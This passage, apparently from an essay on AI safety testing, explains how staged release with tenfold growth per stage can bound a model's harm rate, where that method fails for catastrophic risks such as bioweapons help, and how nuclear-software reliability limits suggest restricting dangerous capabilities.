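| 3 | 0.001% | 10 million | 100 | 2,995,731 | 0.0001% |

By the end, the developer has its three million clean items, all from real use. Each stage exposes ten times as many people as the one before, but starts only after the evidence supports a harm-rate limit ten times lower. If the developer skipped the stages and released a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, about 10,000 of its first 10 million outputs would be harmful.

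This works only if the model and its safeguards stay the same throughout and the judge misses almost nothing. Early users may also be less likely to attack the model than later ones.

Staged release is reasonable for harms that people can tolerate in small numbers, such as an occasional insulting reply. It is a bad way to test whether a model will help with a biological weapon, because the first failure could be a disaster. It would also be very slow, since at the earlier example's rate of 50 weapons requests per million conversations, collecting three million requests would take 60 billion conversations.

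According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidelines for nuclear power don't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must have separate protection instead of relying on proof that the software is more reliable. A developer could similarly assume that a model's refusals are only as reliable as its tests can show, and limit who can use its most dangerous capabilities.
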